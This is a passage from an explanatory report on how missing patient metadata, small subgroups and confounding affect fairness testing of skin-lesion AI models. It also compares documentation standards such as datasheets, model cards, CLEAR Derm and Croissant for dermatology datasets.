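Hospitals can also keep fixed lists for private images by publishing random codes for the images in each set and keeping the key, so that an auditor with access can later check the split. The list is useless if the images are lost. Corrections to a dataset help only the people who find them. To make them easier to find, in 2025 Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues proposed a "living review", a continually updated database that links datasets to later findings about them. Their demonstration covers 16 datasets of skin lesions and chest X-rays, with 24 sets of added labels, reported flaws or derived datasets.

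#### Federated testing

In federated testing, each hospital runs the model on its own patients' images and returns only totals. Suppose a model detects 45 of 50 cancers at one hospital, 60 of 80 at another and 18 of 20 at a third. Its overall sensitivity is 123 of 150, or 82%. Averaging the three hospitals' percentages would give 85%, because the hospital with the most cancers, where sensitivity was lowest, would count no more than the others.

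This method tests a model on new patients without collecting their photographs in one place. The hospitals still have to use the same disease categories, confirm diagnoses in comparable ways and agree on the threshold at which the model classifies a lesion as suspicious. They also need to return totals for each patient group, but if a group has only one or two patients, these totals could reveal something about an individual.

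## What missing patient data does to tests of fairness

A fairness test compares how well a model works for different groups of patients. For each image, the tester needs the model's answer, a reference label and the patient's group.

### Measures to compare

Testers usually compare sensitivity, specificity and AUROC, which can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a model ranks lesions equally well on light and dark skin but gives every lesion on dark skin half the score it would get on light skin. The AUROC is the same for both groups, because halving all of a group's scores doesn't change their order. But at a threshold of 0.5, the model flags a cancer that scores 0.8 on light skin and misses a similar one on dark skin, which scores 0.4.

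Checking calibration would reveal the problem. A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often lesions turn out to be cancer, so that about 20 of every 100 lesions with a score of 0.2 are cancers. If this model is well calibrated on light skin, about 40 of every 100 lesions with that score on dark skin would be cancers. A doctor who trusted the score would underestimate those patients' risk by half. To check this, testers need the model's scores, not just its yes-or-no answers. Sollis and colleagues examined 37 reviews, none of which systematically evaluated calibration.

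### How many cancers a group needs

A sensitivity means little without the number of cancers behind it. If a model finds 16 of 20 melanomas in a group, its sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. If it finds 320 of 400, the sensitivity is also 80%, but the interval is about 76% to 84%. These intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works better for small groups than the simplest method:

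interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured sensitivity, n is the number of cancers in the group, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

Comparing two groups takes even more data, because both results are uncertain. A tester needs about 290 cancers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between sensitivities of 80% and 70%. If one in 20 cancers in an archive is on dark skin, the archive must contain about 5,800 cancers. With DDI, which has 48 cancers on skin types V and VI and 49 on types I and II, a tester can reliably detect only gaps of roughly 25 to 30 percentage points or more.

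Some tests use only part of DDI. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* used 102 of its images. A random sample of that size would include only seven or eight cancers on skin types V and VI.

### Blank and partly filled group fields

A good overall result does not show that a model works well for a small group of patients. Suppose a model detects 875 of 1,000 cancers, a sensitivity of 87.5%, and 50 of the cancers are on dark skin but nobody recorded which ones. The model may have found all 50 or none of them.

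A partly filled field can be more misleading than a blank one because the tester can still calculate a result. In the next example, only one of two clinics records skin type. The table shows how many cancers a model detects.

| | Clinic that records skin type | Clinic that doesn't | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 360 of 400 (90%) | 510 of 600 (85%) | 870 of 1,000 (87%) |
| Dark skin | 36 of 40 (90%) | 96 of 160 (60%) | 132 of 200 (66%) |

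The tester can compare skin types only at the first clinic and finds no gap there, but the gap across all patients is 21 percentage points. More images from the first clinic would narrow the confidence intervals but would not correct the estimate.

Testers can look for this problem by comparing the model's results on images with and without a recorded skin type. In the example, the model detects 396 of 440 cancers (90%) with a recorded skin type and 606 of 760 (80%) without one. That difference is a reason not to assume that the clinics are alike, but it doesn't show how the model performs on dark skin at the second clinic.

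### Combining skin types

Researchers often combine skin types because some groups are small. Suppose a test set has 100 cancers on types IV to VI. The model detects 63 of 70 on type IV, 20 of 25 on type V and 1 of 5 on type VI. The combined sensitivity is 84%, although the model misses four of the five cancers on the darkest skin.

One of five is a very uncertain result, with an interval of 4% to 62%, but it is still worth publishing. If five studies each found one of five, readers could pool the results to get five of 25, or 20%, with an interval of 9% to 39%. They can't do this if every study publishes only the combined figure.

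Grouping skin types also limits what reviews can find. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* compares types I to III with types IV to VI. It found that accuracy tended to be lower on the darker types, but the comparison doesn't show whether accuracy was lowest on type VI.

### What DDI revealed

Daneshjou and colleagues designed DDI to make images of light and dark skin as comparable as possible. They tried to match each lesion on type V or VI skin with a lesion of the same diagnosis on type I or II skin. The two patients had to be of the same sex and no more than ten years apart in age. Their diagnoses also had to fall within the same three-year period, because phone cameras improve. When the team found no exact match, it accepted a similar diagnosis, such as another non-melanoma skin cancer. Photo quality scores did not differ significantly between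 the two groups.

This produced 208 images of types I and II and 207 of types V and VI. The other 241 images, of types III and IV, are an unmatched convenience sample, so comparisons with them are less reliable.

The team tested three models. ModelDerm is an existing algorithm that outsiders can query online. DeepDerm is the team's version of a well-known Stanford skin cancer model, and the third model was trained on HAM10000. The table shows their AUROCs, with confidence intervals from Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues (2021), *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, an earlier paper on the same project with the same number of images in these two groups.

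| Model | Original test data | Types I and II | Types V and VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 (0.55–0.73) | 0.55 (0.46–0.64) |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 (0.50–0.71) | 0.50 (0.41–0.58) |
| HAM10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 (0.63–0.79) | 0.57 (0.48–0.67) |

All three models did worse on dark skin. The intervals in each row overlap, but this doesn't rule out a real difference. An interval for the gap itself is a better check. For the HAM10000 model, the gap is 0.15, with an approximate interval of 0.03 to 0.27, calculated from the published intervals. For the other two models, the interval for the gap includes zero.

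The evidence that ModelDerm and DeepDerm perform worse on darker skin is stronger at the thresholds they used. ModelDerm's sensitivity was 41% on skin types I and II and 12% on types V and VI. DeepDerm's was 69% and 23%, with confidence intervals that are far apart (55% to 80% and 13% to 37%). The HAM10000 model found only about 4% of cancers overall, too few for a useful comparison of sensitivity.

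Skin tone explains only part of the models' poor performance. Every model's AUROC fell more from its original test data to DDI's light-skin images than from those images to DDI's dark-skin images. All of DDI's lesions had looked suspicious enough to biopsy, and many were rare. With the rare diseases excluded, ModelDerm no longer did worse on dark skin (AUROC 0.70) than on light skin (0.68), but the other two models still performed worse on dark skin.

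Dermatologists who judged the same photographs also detected a smaller share of the cancers on dark skin (sensitivity 59%) than on light skin (72%). With fewer than 50 cancers in each group, that gap could be due to chance, despite the very small p-value in the preprint. If the gap is real, test sets that use dermatologists' opinions as reference labels have more wrong labels for dark skin.

#### The effect of fine-tuning

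Daneshjou and colleagues then fine-tuned DeepDerm and the HAM10000 model by continuing their training on DDI images. DeepDerm's AUROC rose to 0.72 on types I and II and 0.74 on types V and VI, while the HAM10000 model reached 0.74 and 0.77. Both models improved on both groups, and the gaps between the groups closed.

This is encouraging because it shows that a few hundred well-chosen images can make a large difference. But the extra training images and the test images both came from Stanford, so fine-tuning could have helped the models adapt to Stanford's photographs and mix of biopsied lesions, as well as to darker skin. Repeating the test at another hospital would show whether the improvement holds there.

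### GPT-5.2 and melanoma

*Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* (Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang, 2026) tested a general-purpose OpenAI model from December 2025 on 460 lesions from MILK10k, a dataset with histopathology results and skin tone labels from 0 (darkest) to 5 (lightest). Only six lesions were rated 0, so the researchers combined them with group 1. After they excluded lesions that were neither clearly benign nor clearly malignant, the combined group had 92 lesions, so they randomly chose 92 from each of the other four groups.

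GPT-5.2 classified each lesion as malignant or not. The next table shows its results when it was given only the dermoscopic image. The counts and intervals are calculated from the published percentages.

| Skin tone group | Cancers detected | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (darkest) | 30 of 38 | 79% (64–89%) | 52% |
| 2 | 40 of 48 | 83% (70–91%) | 48% |
| 3 | 19 of 48 | 40% (27–54%) | 68% |
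| 4 | 18 of 48 | 38% (25–52%) | 45% |
| 5 (lightest) | 23 of 48 | 48% (34–62%) | 64% |

GPT-5.2's performance did not decline on darker skin, as Frederickson and colleagues report, but it varied too much to support their conclusion that it was broadly consistent across skin tones. The model detected 70 of 86 cancers (81%) in the two darkest groups and only 60 of 144 (42%) in the other three. If sensitivity were the same in groups 2 and 4, a gap as large as the one observed between them would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests, even allowing for the ten possible pairs of groups. The paper also reports no significant differences in F1 score, which is hard to reconcile with scores ranging from 0.40 to 0.72.

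GPT-5.2 also wrongly flagged 50% of benign lesions in the two darkest groups, compared with 41% in the others. It was therefore more likely to call a lesion malignant on darker skin. Skin colour could explain this, but the researchers balanced the groups by skin tone, not diagnosis, so the cancers in the lighter groups may have been of different types or harder to recognise.

Anyone can investigate this, because Frederickson and colleagues published the identifiers of all 460 lesions. In their other task, which was easier for the model, the model's top three suggestions included a correct diagnosis for 62% to 70% of lesions in every group. The researchers did not assess calibration.

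### Benign lesions on Black patients' hands and feet

*Dermatoscopic features and potential pitfalls of artificial intelligence–based analysis*, a 2024 research letter by Mitre, Hosein and colleagues, examines benign pigmented acral lesions (those on the hands and feet) in Black patients. It covers 249 lesions in 100 patients and tests the algorithm that won the 2020 ISIC challenge, according to *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Ivanovic, Popa and colleagues, 2026).

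At a threshold meant to detect 95% of melanomas, the algorithm's specificity was 4.3% on palms and soles, 1.4% on the backs of hands and feet, and 0% on nails, so it flagged nearly every benign lesion at these sites. Ivanovic and colleagues compare this with a specificity of 37.4% in a mostly White cohort and describe the difference as "critical algorithmic bias".

The patients averaged about 2.5 lesions each, so the results are less precise than 249 separate patients would provide. One person's lesions share the same skin and usually the same clinic and camera. A common formula for the effective sample size is:

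effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of lesions, m is the average number per patient, and r measures how similar the results are within one patient. If r is 0.5, the 249 lesions provide about as much information as 143 independent ones. A tester can't make this correction without patient identifiers. The correction hardly matters in this case because the specificity is so low.

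The cause of the low specificity is less clear. The White cohort probably comes from the PROVE-AI study, in which Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023) tested an algorithm on patients having a biopsy to rule out melanoma. If so, the two groups differ in body site as well as race. Pigment in the ridged and furrowed skin of the palms and soles forms patterns that don't occur elsewhere. An algorithm trained mostly on images of backs and legs might therefore flag benign lesions on the feet of patients of any race.

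Normal pigmentation in Black patients could also contribute. In the parallel ridge pattern, pigment follows the raised ridges of the skin. HealthDay's *Dermoscopic patterns identified for acral lentiginous melanoma* (2026) describes a review that found this pattern in 79.6% of acral melanomas and 0.6% of acral moles. But MDedge's *Dx Across the Skin Color Spectrum* reports that, in a group of Black patients with skin cancer, the healthy skin around the lesion often had the same pattern. An algorithm that treats the pattern as a sign of melanoma could raise false alarms for such patients.

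To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to test the algorithm separately on benign acral and non-acral lesions in Black patients and in White patients. That would require the patient's race and the body site for every image. Whatever the cause, a tool that flags almost all of these lesions can't help a doctor decide which ones to biopsy.

### When groups differ in more than skin tone

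A gap between light and dark skin may come from another difference between the groups, such as the body site of the lesions. This is called confounding. According to *Dermatoscopy of Neoplastic Skin Lesions*, acral melanomas make up more than 70% of melanomas in African Americans but less than 10% in White patients.

Suppose a model detects 50% of acral melanomas and 90% of others, regardless of skin tone. Its sensitivity is then 62% in a dark-skin group where 70% of melanomas are acral, and 88% in a light-skin group where 5% are. The gap is 26 percentage points, even though skin tone doesn't affect how well the model detects either kind of melanoma.

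If the dataset includes body site, the tester can calculate each group's sensitivity separately for acral and other melanomas, then combine the results using the same mix for both groups:

adjusted sensitivity = a × acral sensitivity + (1 − a) × non-acral sensitivity

If the acral share, a, is set to 20% for both groups, the adjusted sensitivity is 82% in each, and the gap disappears. The developers should therefore collect more images of acral melanomas, because more images of moles on dark-skinned arms wouldn't help. The unadjusted gap still matters, because the model would miss a larger share of melanomas in dark-skinned patients until the developers fixed it.

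Confounding can also hide a gap in performance between groups. If patients in one group see a doctor later than those in another, their cancers may be larger and easier to recognise. A model could then seem to work equally well for both groups while doing worse on the first group's early cancers. Checking for this requires data on the thickness or stage of each tumour.

Differences between cameras and clinics can also be mistaken for effects of skin tone. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* found that accuracy was lower in community and smartphone settings. If a dataset's dark-skin images come mostly from phones and its light-skin images from specialist clinics, the tester needs to know the device and setting to separate their effects from that of skin tone. Biopsy practice matters too, because a clinic that biopsies only the most suspicious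 lesions contributes a different mix of cases from one that biopsies more freely.

#### Disease mix or skin tone

In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether a change in diseases or skin tone affects performance more. They trained a model on HAM10000 and the 2019 ISIC data, then used its internal image features to sort images from familiar and unfamiliar sources. Balanced accuracy was 0.62 on the familiar cancer data and 0.21 on SCIN, which contains mostly rashes and other non-cancerous conditions. On DDI, which they used to test the effect of skin tone, the difference between the best and worst skin type groups was 0.14, and it ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 across the study's four models. They conclude that the change in diseases had a much larger effect than skin tone.

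That conclusion may be right, but the experiment can't establish it. The cancer images were dermoscopic, while members of the public supplied SCIN's photographs, so the kind of image changed along with the diseases. The measures also differ. The SCIN test had seven categories and the DDI test had two, so a drop of 0.41 on one isn't directly comparable with a gap of 0.14 on the other.

The DDI gaps could also be largely due to chance. Each skin type group had only 55 to 77 test images. Suppose a model has 60% sensitivity and specificity in all three groups, and each group has 65 test images, a quarter of them cancers. The best and worst groups would still differ by about 0.12 on average. The published confidence intervals all exclude zero, but this isn't evidence of a real gap, because the difference between the best and worst group can't be negative.

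Kunwor and colleagues acknowledge that their skin tone test is too small to support strong claims about which skin tones the models handle worst. The cancer model performed worst on the lightest group, while DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, performed worst on the darkest. The upper ends of the intervals range from 0.20 to 0.31, so the data also don't show that the effect of skin tone is small. Kunwor and colleagues suggest that a better test would use a dataset that records both skin tone and condition under one set of labels.

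### Auditing a dataset before training

Some confounders are visible in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed G-AUDIT to find them. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works, and The Jerusalem Post reported on it in August 2026 (*New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*).

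As an example, the newspaper describes a dataset that combines images from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The cancer clinic uses a different camera and often puts a ruler beside the lesion. A model can learn to associate the ruler and the camera with cancer, then fail on phone photographs taken without either.

For every attribute in the metadata, G-AUDIT measures utility and detectability. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis. It is based on mutual information:

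utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis Y, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. Suppose two clinics supply equal numbers of images, and cancer appears in 80% of the images from one and 20% from the other, so half of all images show cancer. The uncertainty is 1 bit if the clinic is unknown and 0.72 bits if it is known, so the utility is the difference, 0.28 bits. If half of the images from each clinic showed cancer, the utility would be zero.

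Detectability is how well a model can predict the attribute from the image. To measure it, G-AUDIT trains a separate model to predict, for example, the clinic. For skin images, it does this separately for benign and malignant lesions, so that the model can't predict the clinic from signs of cancer alone. An attribute that is both useful and detectable could serve as a shortcut. *Data AUDIT*, a 2023 forerunner, tested the approach by adding artificial marks to images and training hundreds of models on them.

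Drenkow and colleagues ran G-AUDIT on the 2019 ISIC training data.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Body site | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin type | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year and image size posed the greatest risk as shortcuts, probably because they reveal the camera or clinic. To estimate how much harm such shortcuts could do, the researchers added an artificial mark with a similar link to the diagnosis and trained a model on the altered images. When they reversed the link in the test images, AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is roughly a worst case, because the mark was easier to detect than any real attribute.

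The zero for skin type means that knowing the skin type did not help predict whether a lesion was malignant. A model trained on these images could still work better on some skin types than on others. Drenkow and colleagues excluded every image with a missing attribute. Few ISIC images have a recorded skin type, so this rule may have removed most of the dataset. They list race among the dataset's attributes but give no result for it.

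G-AUDIT needs a diagnosis for each image and a value for every attribute the auditor wants to examine, such as age, sex, race, skin type, body site, clinic, device or collection date. It can't directly assess an attribute missing from the metadata, although a related field can provide a clue, as image size did for the camera. People must then decide whether a link between an attribute and the diagnosis is legitimate. Age, for example, legitimately helps predict skin cancer because the disease is more common in older people.

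### Whether to record race, skin tone or both

Some researchers argue that fairness tests should use skin tone instead of race. Pham and colleagues prefer that studies measure skin tone and warn against using broad racial or ethnic categories as biological substitutes for pigmentation.

This argument is strong when the question is how skin colour affects an image. Suppose a model detects 80% of cancers on medium-brown skin and 50% on very dark skin. If 80% of the cancers among Black patients in one dataset are on medium-brown skin and the rest are on very dark skin, the model's sensitivity for Black patients is 74%. In another dataset where the split is reversed, its sensitivity is 56%. Results by race would make the same model look much worse in the second dataset, while results by measured skin tone would be the same in both.

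Replacing race with Fitzpatrick type would not provide a measurement of skin colour. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites research that casts doubt on the validity and repeatability of Fitzpatrick type for testing fairness in AI. Even an accurate measurement of colour would leave out how a patient reached the clinic and what happened afterwards.

Those differences are a reason to record race. MDedge attributes the high death rate from acral melanoma among Black patients partly to patients and clinicians not expecting melanoma in Black people, which limits screening and education. A model that works equally well on every skin tone could still do little for patients who are never referred for imaging. Pham and colleagues add that an accurate tool can widen disparities if it is available only where dermatologists are already concentrated. To detect these problems, researchers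 need to compare referrals, waiting times and stage at diagnosis by race.

Race is only a rough guide to a patient's access to care. Insurance, distance from a specialist and time to biopsy measure access more directly and make it clearer what to fix. But these fields can't fully replace race, because a well-insured Black patient who lives near a specialist may still see a doctor who doesn't consider melanoma. Leaving race out of the data also doesn't guarantee that a model won't use it. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* reports that chest X-ray models can encode demographic information that nobody supplied.

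The best approach is to record patients' self-reported race and measure their skin tone separately, because the two reveal different problems.

A more basic objection is that documentation corrects nothing by itself. A model can't learn to recognise disease on type VI skin from a dataset with no images of it, even if every skin type label is correct. In the DDI study, the gap closed after the researchers trained the models on more varied images. Researchers can also collect diverse data and then ignore the labels, as in the 22 studies that had skin of colour in their training data but published no results by skin type.

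Missing documentation can also prevent researchers from correcting a model's uneven performance. Daneshjou and colleagues tried three training methods meant to make DeepDerm perform more evenly across groups. One, GroupDRO, gives more weight to the groups on which the model does worst. The researchers wanted to define the groups by skin type, but the training data didn't include it, so they used the five source datasets, split into benign and malignant images, assuming that skin colour varied between sources.

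None of the methods closed the gap. With GroupDRO, AUROC was 0.62 on types I and II and 0.50 on types V and VI, almost the same as before. The researchers blamed the lack of diverse training images rather than the methods. That is plausible, but the groups were also a poor substitute for skin type. If every source contained mostly images of light skin, the methods had no group in which poor performance on dark skin would stand out. Skin type labels would have let the researchers try the methods as intended and count the training images of dark skin.

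## What datasheets, model cards and reporting checklists ask for

Researchers have proposed several kinds of document that would reveal gaps like DeepDerm's missing skin type labels before anyone trains or uses a model. A datasheet describes a dataset, and the dataset's creators write it as they collect and release the images. A model card describes a trained model, and developers publish the two together. A reporting checklist lists what a study's paper should contain. Authors can follow it as they write, and peer reviewers can use it to check for omissions.

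### Datasheets for datasets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) adapts the datasheet from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet that gives its operating characteristics and test results. The template has more than 50 questions in seven groups: why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, how they processed and labelled it, what it is suitable for, how they distribute it and who maintains it.

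Creators should read all the questions before they collect any data, then answer each group at the relevant stage. If a dermatology team first reads the question about patient groups on the day of release, it will be too late to ask patients how easily they sunburn.

Several datasheet questions address problems that have made skin image datasets hard to use. Creators have to describe any links between records, such as two photographs of one lesion, and any known errors or duplicates. They also have to explain why any information is missing from individual records, whether they kept the unprocessed originals, and how they will announce corrections. The question about patient groups gives age and gender as examples but not skin tone, so a dermatology team would have to add skin tone. Gebru and colleagues expect each field to adapt the template.

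Gebru and colleagues tried early versions of the datasheet questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so Gebru and colleagues moved them into the other sections. They also reworded questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. On the advice of lawyers, they replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones that don't require dataset creators to make legal judgements.

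### Model cards

A model card is a one- or two-page record. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. It recommends that developers report results with confidence intervals for separate groups and for combinations of groups, such as women with dark skin. Fitzpatrick skin type is one of its examples of a way to group people.

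In the "factors" section of a model card, developers first list everything that could plausibly affect performance, including cameras and lighting as well as patient groups. They then list the factors they actually tested and explain any difference between the two lists. Mitchell and colleagues' example card, for a model that detects smiles, lists skin type as a relevant factor but gives results only for age and gender, because no public smile dataset had skin type labels. The card's caveats section recommends test images labelled for skin type, camera and lighting.

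The requirements for training data are looser. Developers who can't describe it in full, for example because it is proprietary, should at least give the share of each group in it. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend a new card for every release. A skin app can change as much between updates as the toxic-comment detector in their second example, which compares two versions and shows that the first performs poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian".

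### The Dataset Nutrition Label

The Data Nutrition Project introduced its label in 2018, modelled on the nutrition facts on food. Data scientists told the team that a single fixed summary couldn't be relevant to everyone, since they usually came to a dataset with a particular use in mind. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022) describes a second version, in which users choose their intended use and see the warnings that apply to it. Many of the label's general questions come from datasheets.

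The project worked with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center on nutrition labels for the 2018 and 2020 ISIC melanoma datasets. It has since published one for SLICE-3D, the lesion images cropped from total body photographs for the 2024 ISIC challenge. Li, Taylor and colleagues (2025) explain how they made the SLICE-3D label in *Improving dataset transparency in dermatologic Artificial Intelligence using a dataset nutrition label*. They answered about 60 questions using the dataset's paper, its Kaggle page and correspondence with its curators. Two dermatologists who research AI then reviewed the draft.

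The finished label warns users that SLICE-3D has no skin tone information, few malignant lesions compared with benign ones, and no images of some rare diagnoses, such as Merkel cell carcinoma. It lists triage from ordinary photographs as a suitable use and cautions against using models trained on the data for people with darker skin. Each risk is marked green for safe, yellow for risky or grey for unknown. Without the grey category, users could mistake a missing answer for a low risk.

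Outsiders can write a label for a dataset only if they can get the data or reach people who know it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the work takes time and judgement, so two teams might write different labels for the same dataset. They also call the label's effect on which datasets people choose "underexplored".

### CLEAR Derm

CLEAR Derm is a reporting checklist for dermatology AI. Daneshjou and colleagues published it in December 2021 on behalf of the 19 members of ISIC's working group on AI. Their literature search found 650 articles, 17 of which contained specific guidelines, and the experts suggested 34 more articles on factors that affect AI diagnosis. Each expert also proposed checklist items independently, and two members combined the suggestions into a draft.

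All 19 members commented on the draft in the first round. In the second, 14 commented, which led to one extra item, and the other five agreed by email. The consensus was unanimous, but the group was small and its members worked mainly at universities, hospitals and technology companies. Two of them, Tschandl and Kittler, had helped create HAM10000. Members with this experience know the data's weaknesses well, but patients or regulators might have chosen different priorities.

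The checklist has 25 items: 15 on data, four on technique, four on technical assessment and two on application. For each item, the reader marks whether a description is present.

#### Patient information (items 7 to 9)

Item 7 covers where patients live, their sex and gender, their race or ethnicity, and how the authors obtained this information. The accompanying text adds age and body site, but the item doesn't mention age, so authors who work only from the checklist could leave it out.

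Under item 8, authors report skin tone and how they assessed it. They should name the scale, say whether someone applied it in person or to a photograph, and discuss its limitations. For example, a paper that reports "30% of patients had type V or VI skin" should also explain how the types were assigned, such as "two dermatologists estimated Fitzpatrick type from photographs, and a third decided when they disagreed".

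Item 9 covers biases that could result from the patient information. If the information is unavailable, authors should explain the drawbacks of not having it. A study that uses HAM10000 can therefore follow the guidance without skin tone data, as long as its authors say that the data is missing and explain what readers can't conclude as a result.

#### Data splits and external tests (items 10 to 12)

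These items cover how authors divided their images, how many are in each set, and whether they used an external test set. Authors should explain why they chose those sizes and state which images they excluded. They should also compare the sets, for example by clinic, device and patient population. Daneshjou and colleagues prefer test images that differ from the training images, because testing on different images better shows how a model will perform elsewhere.

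Under the guidance, the training, validation and test sets must be independent. Authors should describe possible sources of leakage, such as inconsistent patient labels, and what they did about them. But the guidance doesn't require a search for duplicates, so a team could in good faith report an external test on a dataset that has a different name from its training data but contains some of the same images.

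#### Diagnoses (items 16 to 18)

Under item 16, authors explain how they labelled the images and why they chose that method. Under item 17, disease names should come from existing image repositories and public vocabularies such as ICD-11 and SNOMED CT whenever possible. These two sources can conflict. For instance, a repository label in HAM10000 combines actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease, which medical vocabularies list as separate diseases. Authors should therefore explain how they chose their terms rather than just call them "standard".

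Item 18 covers histopathology for cancers. For benign growths and inflammatory diseases, where biopsies are often unavailable, authors must describe and justify another method. Daneshjou and colleagues say more research is needed to establish a standard for these labels.

#### The remaining items

Much of the rest concerns the images. Authors should report the type of camera, who took the pictures, the lighting, and artifacts such as pen marks and rulers. They should also keep the technical information in the images' EXIF data, as far as privacy law allows. HAM10000's creators deleted all the EXIF data to protect patients. Future collectors could delete dates and locations but keep the camera model.

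Authors should give outsiders a way to test the algorithm and, if possible, report results by patient group and by image artifact. They should also name the intended user, because the consequences of an error can depend on who is using the algorithm. If it misses 5% of melanomas, a doctor may notice some of the mistakes, but a patient using an app alone may be falsely reassured.

### Standards for health research in general

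*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents STANDING Together, an international set of recommendations for health datasets. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, a much wider group than for CLEAR Derm, and 194 of them voted in a Delphi process. A committee of 12 patients and members of the public advised throughout. At the final meeting, an item needed at least 70% of the votes to be kept.

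Of the 29 recommendations, 18 are for people who create datasets and 11 are for people who use them. Creators should describe where the data came from, which groups it includes, how it may change over time and how it could be biased. Dataset users should identify groups that already have worse health outcomes related to the AI tool's purpose, then check how well the tool works for those groups.

The recommendations don't list race or ethnicity by name. According to *Data Fit for Health Equity* (Laws and Cockburn, 2025), this is because such categories depend heavily on culture, so users need to define the ones that matter in their setting. A Tanzanian hospital has little use for the category "Hispanic", for example. The drawback is that a dermatology team could decide skin tone isn't relevant. CLEAR Derm names skin tone explicitly, so the two standards work well together.

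TRIPOD+AI (2024) and STARD-AI (2025) are reporting guidelines for research papers. TRIPOD+AI is for studies that develop or evaluate a model that predicts a diagnosis or a future outcome, such as a study that trains a melanoma classifier. STARD-AI is for studies that measure how accurately an AI system diagnoses a condition compared with a reference standard, such as a study that tests a finished app against biopsy results. Both cover fairness or algorithmic bias. TRIPOD+AI also has an item on the qualifications and demographic characteristics of people who make subjective assessments of the outcome, which would include dermatologists who label photographs.

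Neither guideline was available when the ISIC group wrote CLEAR Derm. Daneshjou and colleagues thought general guidelines were unlikely to cover issues specific to dermatology, such as skin tone and unstandardized photographs.

Elfer and colleagues focus on how people labelled the images. Their seven-part framework, CLEARR-AI, includes a data dictionary that defines each field, gives its format and explains how the researchers obtained its values. In a dermatology dataset, the dictionary would show whether a column called "skin_type" contains patients' own answers, dermatologists' estimates or software predictions. Researchers who follow the framework also report how they recruited the annotators and what training the annotators had.

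The label on a finished product has different readers from a datasheet. For *Minimum labelling requirements for dermatology artificial intelligence based software as medical device*, Ingvar, Oloruntoba and colleagues (2024) asked an Australian panel what health professionals and the public need to know before they use such software. Someone choosing an app is unlikely to read a datasheet with 50 answers, so the label also has to state the most important limitations.

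### DICOM and Croissant

DICOM and Croissant store information in a form that software can read. DICOM keeps an image and its metadata in one file and now has a version for dermoscopic images. It also has an optional field for ethnic group, which ISIC's upload form lacks.

ISIC released its 2020 challenge images as both DICOM and JPEG files. *A Patient-Centric Dataset of Images and Metadata for Identifying Melanomas* describes the collection, which links lesions from the same patient. ISIC later issued corrected DICOM files because programs that check the format strictly might have had trouble with the first ones. Information stored inside a DICOM file is also easy to lose, since converting the image to JPEG may keep only the picture.

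Croissant, which the industry group MLCommons released in 2024, describes a whole dataset. A Croissant file can list the licence, the version, the columns in each table and a checksum for each data file. An extension has fields for how people collected and annotated the data and for known biases. Software can use the file to find and load a dataset, but someone still has to supply the information. For example, a file can record that a column contains numbers from 1 to 6 without recording whether a dermatologist or an algorithm chose them.

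The table compares the main standards. None is legally binding in itself, although journals, conferences and hospitals can require them.

| Standard | What it describes | Demographics | Diagnoses and other labels | Reuse | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Dataset | Groups and their sizes | How creators obtained and checked them | Licence, suitable uses, updates | No |
| Model card | Trained model | Results by group | Mostly left to dataset documentation | Licence, intended and unsuitable uses | No |
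| Dataset Nutrition Label | Dataset | Missing or underrepresented groups | Annotation methods | Warnings for each use | No |
| CLEAR Derm | Dermatology AI study | Sex, race, location, skin tone and how authors assessed it | Method, standard terms, histopathology for cancers | Image sources, access to the model | Only if a journal requires it |
| STANDING Together | Health dataset and its use | Groups relevant to the setting | Possible sources of bias | Purpose, access, governance | No |
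| TRIPOD+AI | Study of a prediction model | Participants and fairness | Outcome and who assessed it | Access to data and code | Only if a journal requires it |
| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy study | Participants and algorithmic bias | Reference standard | Access to data and code | Only if a journal requires it |
| DICOM | Image file | Fields for age, sex and ethnic group | Diagnoses often kept in separate records | Metadata stays with the image | Only if a buyer or hospital requires it |
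| Croissant | Dataset and its files | Optional fields | Column names and types, optional annotation details | Licence, version, checksums | Only if a conference or repository requires it |

### A datasheet for HAM10000

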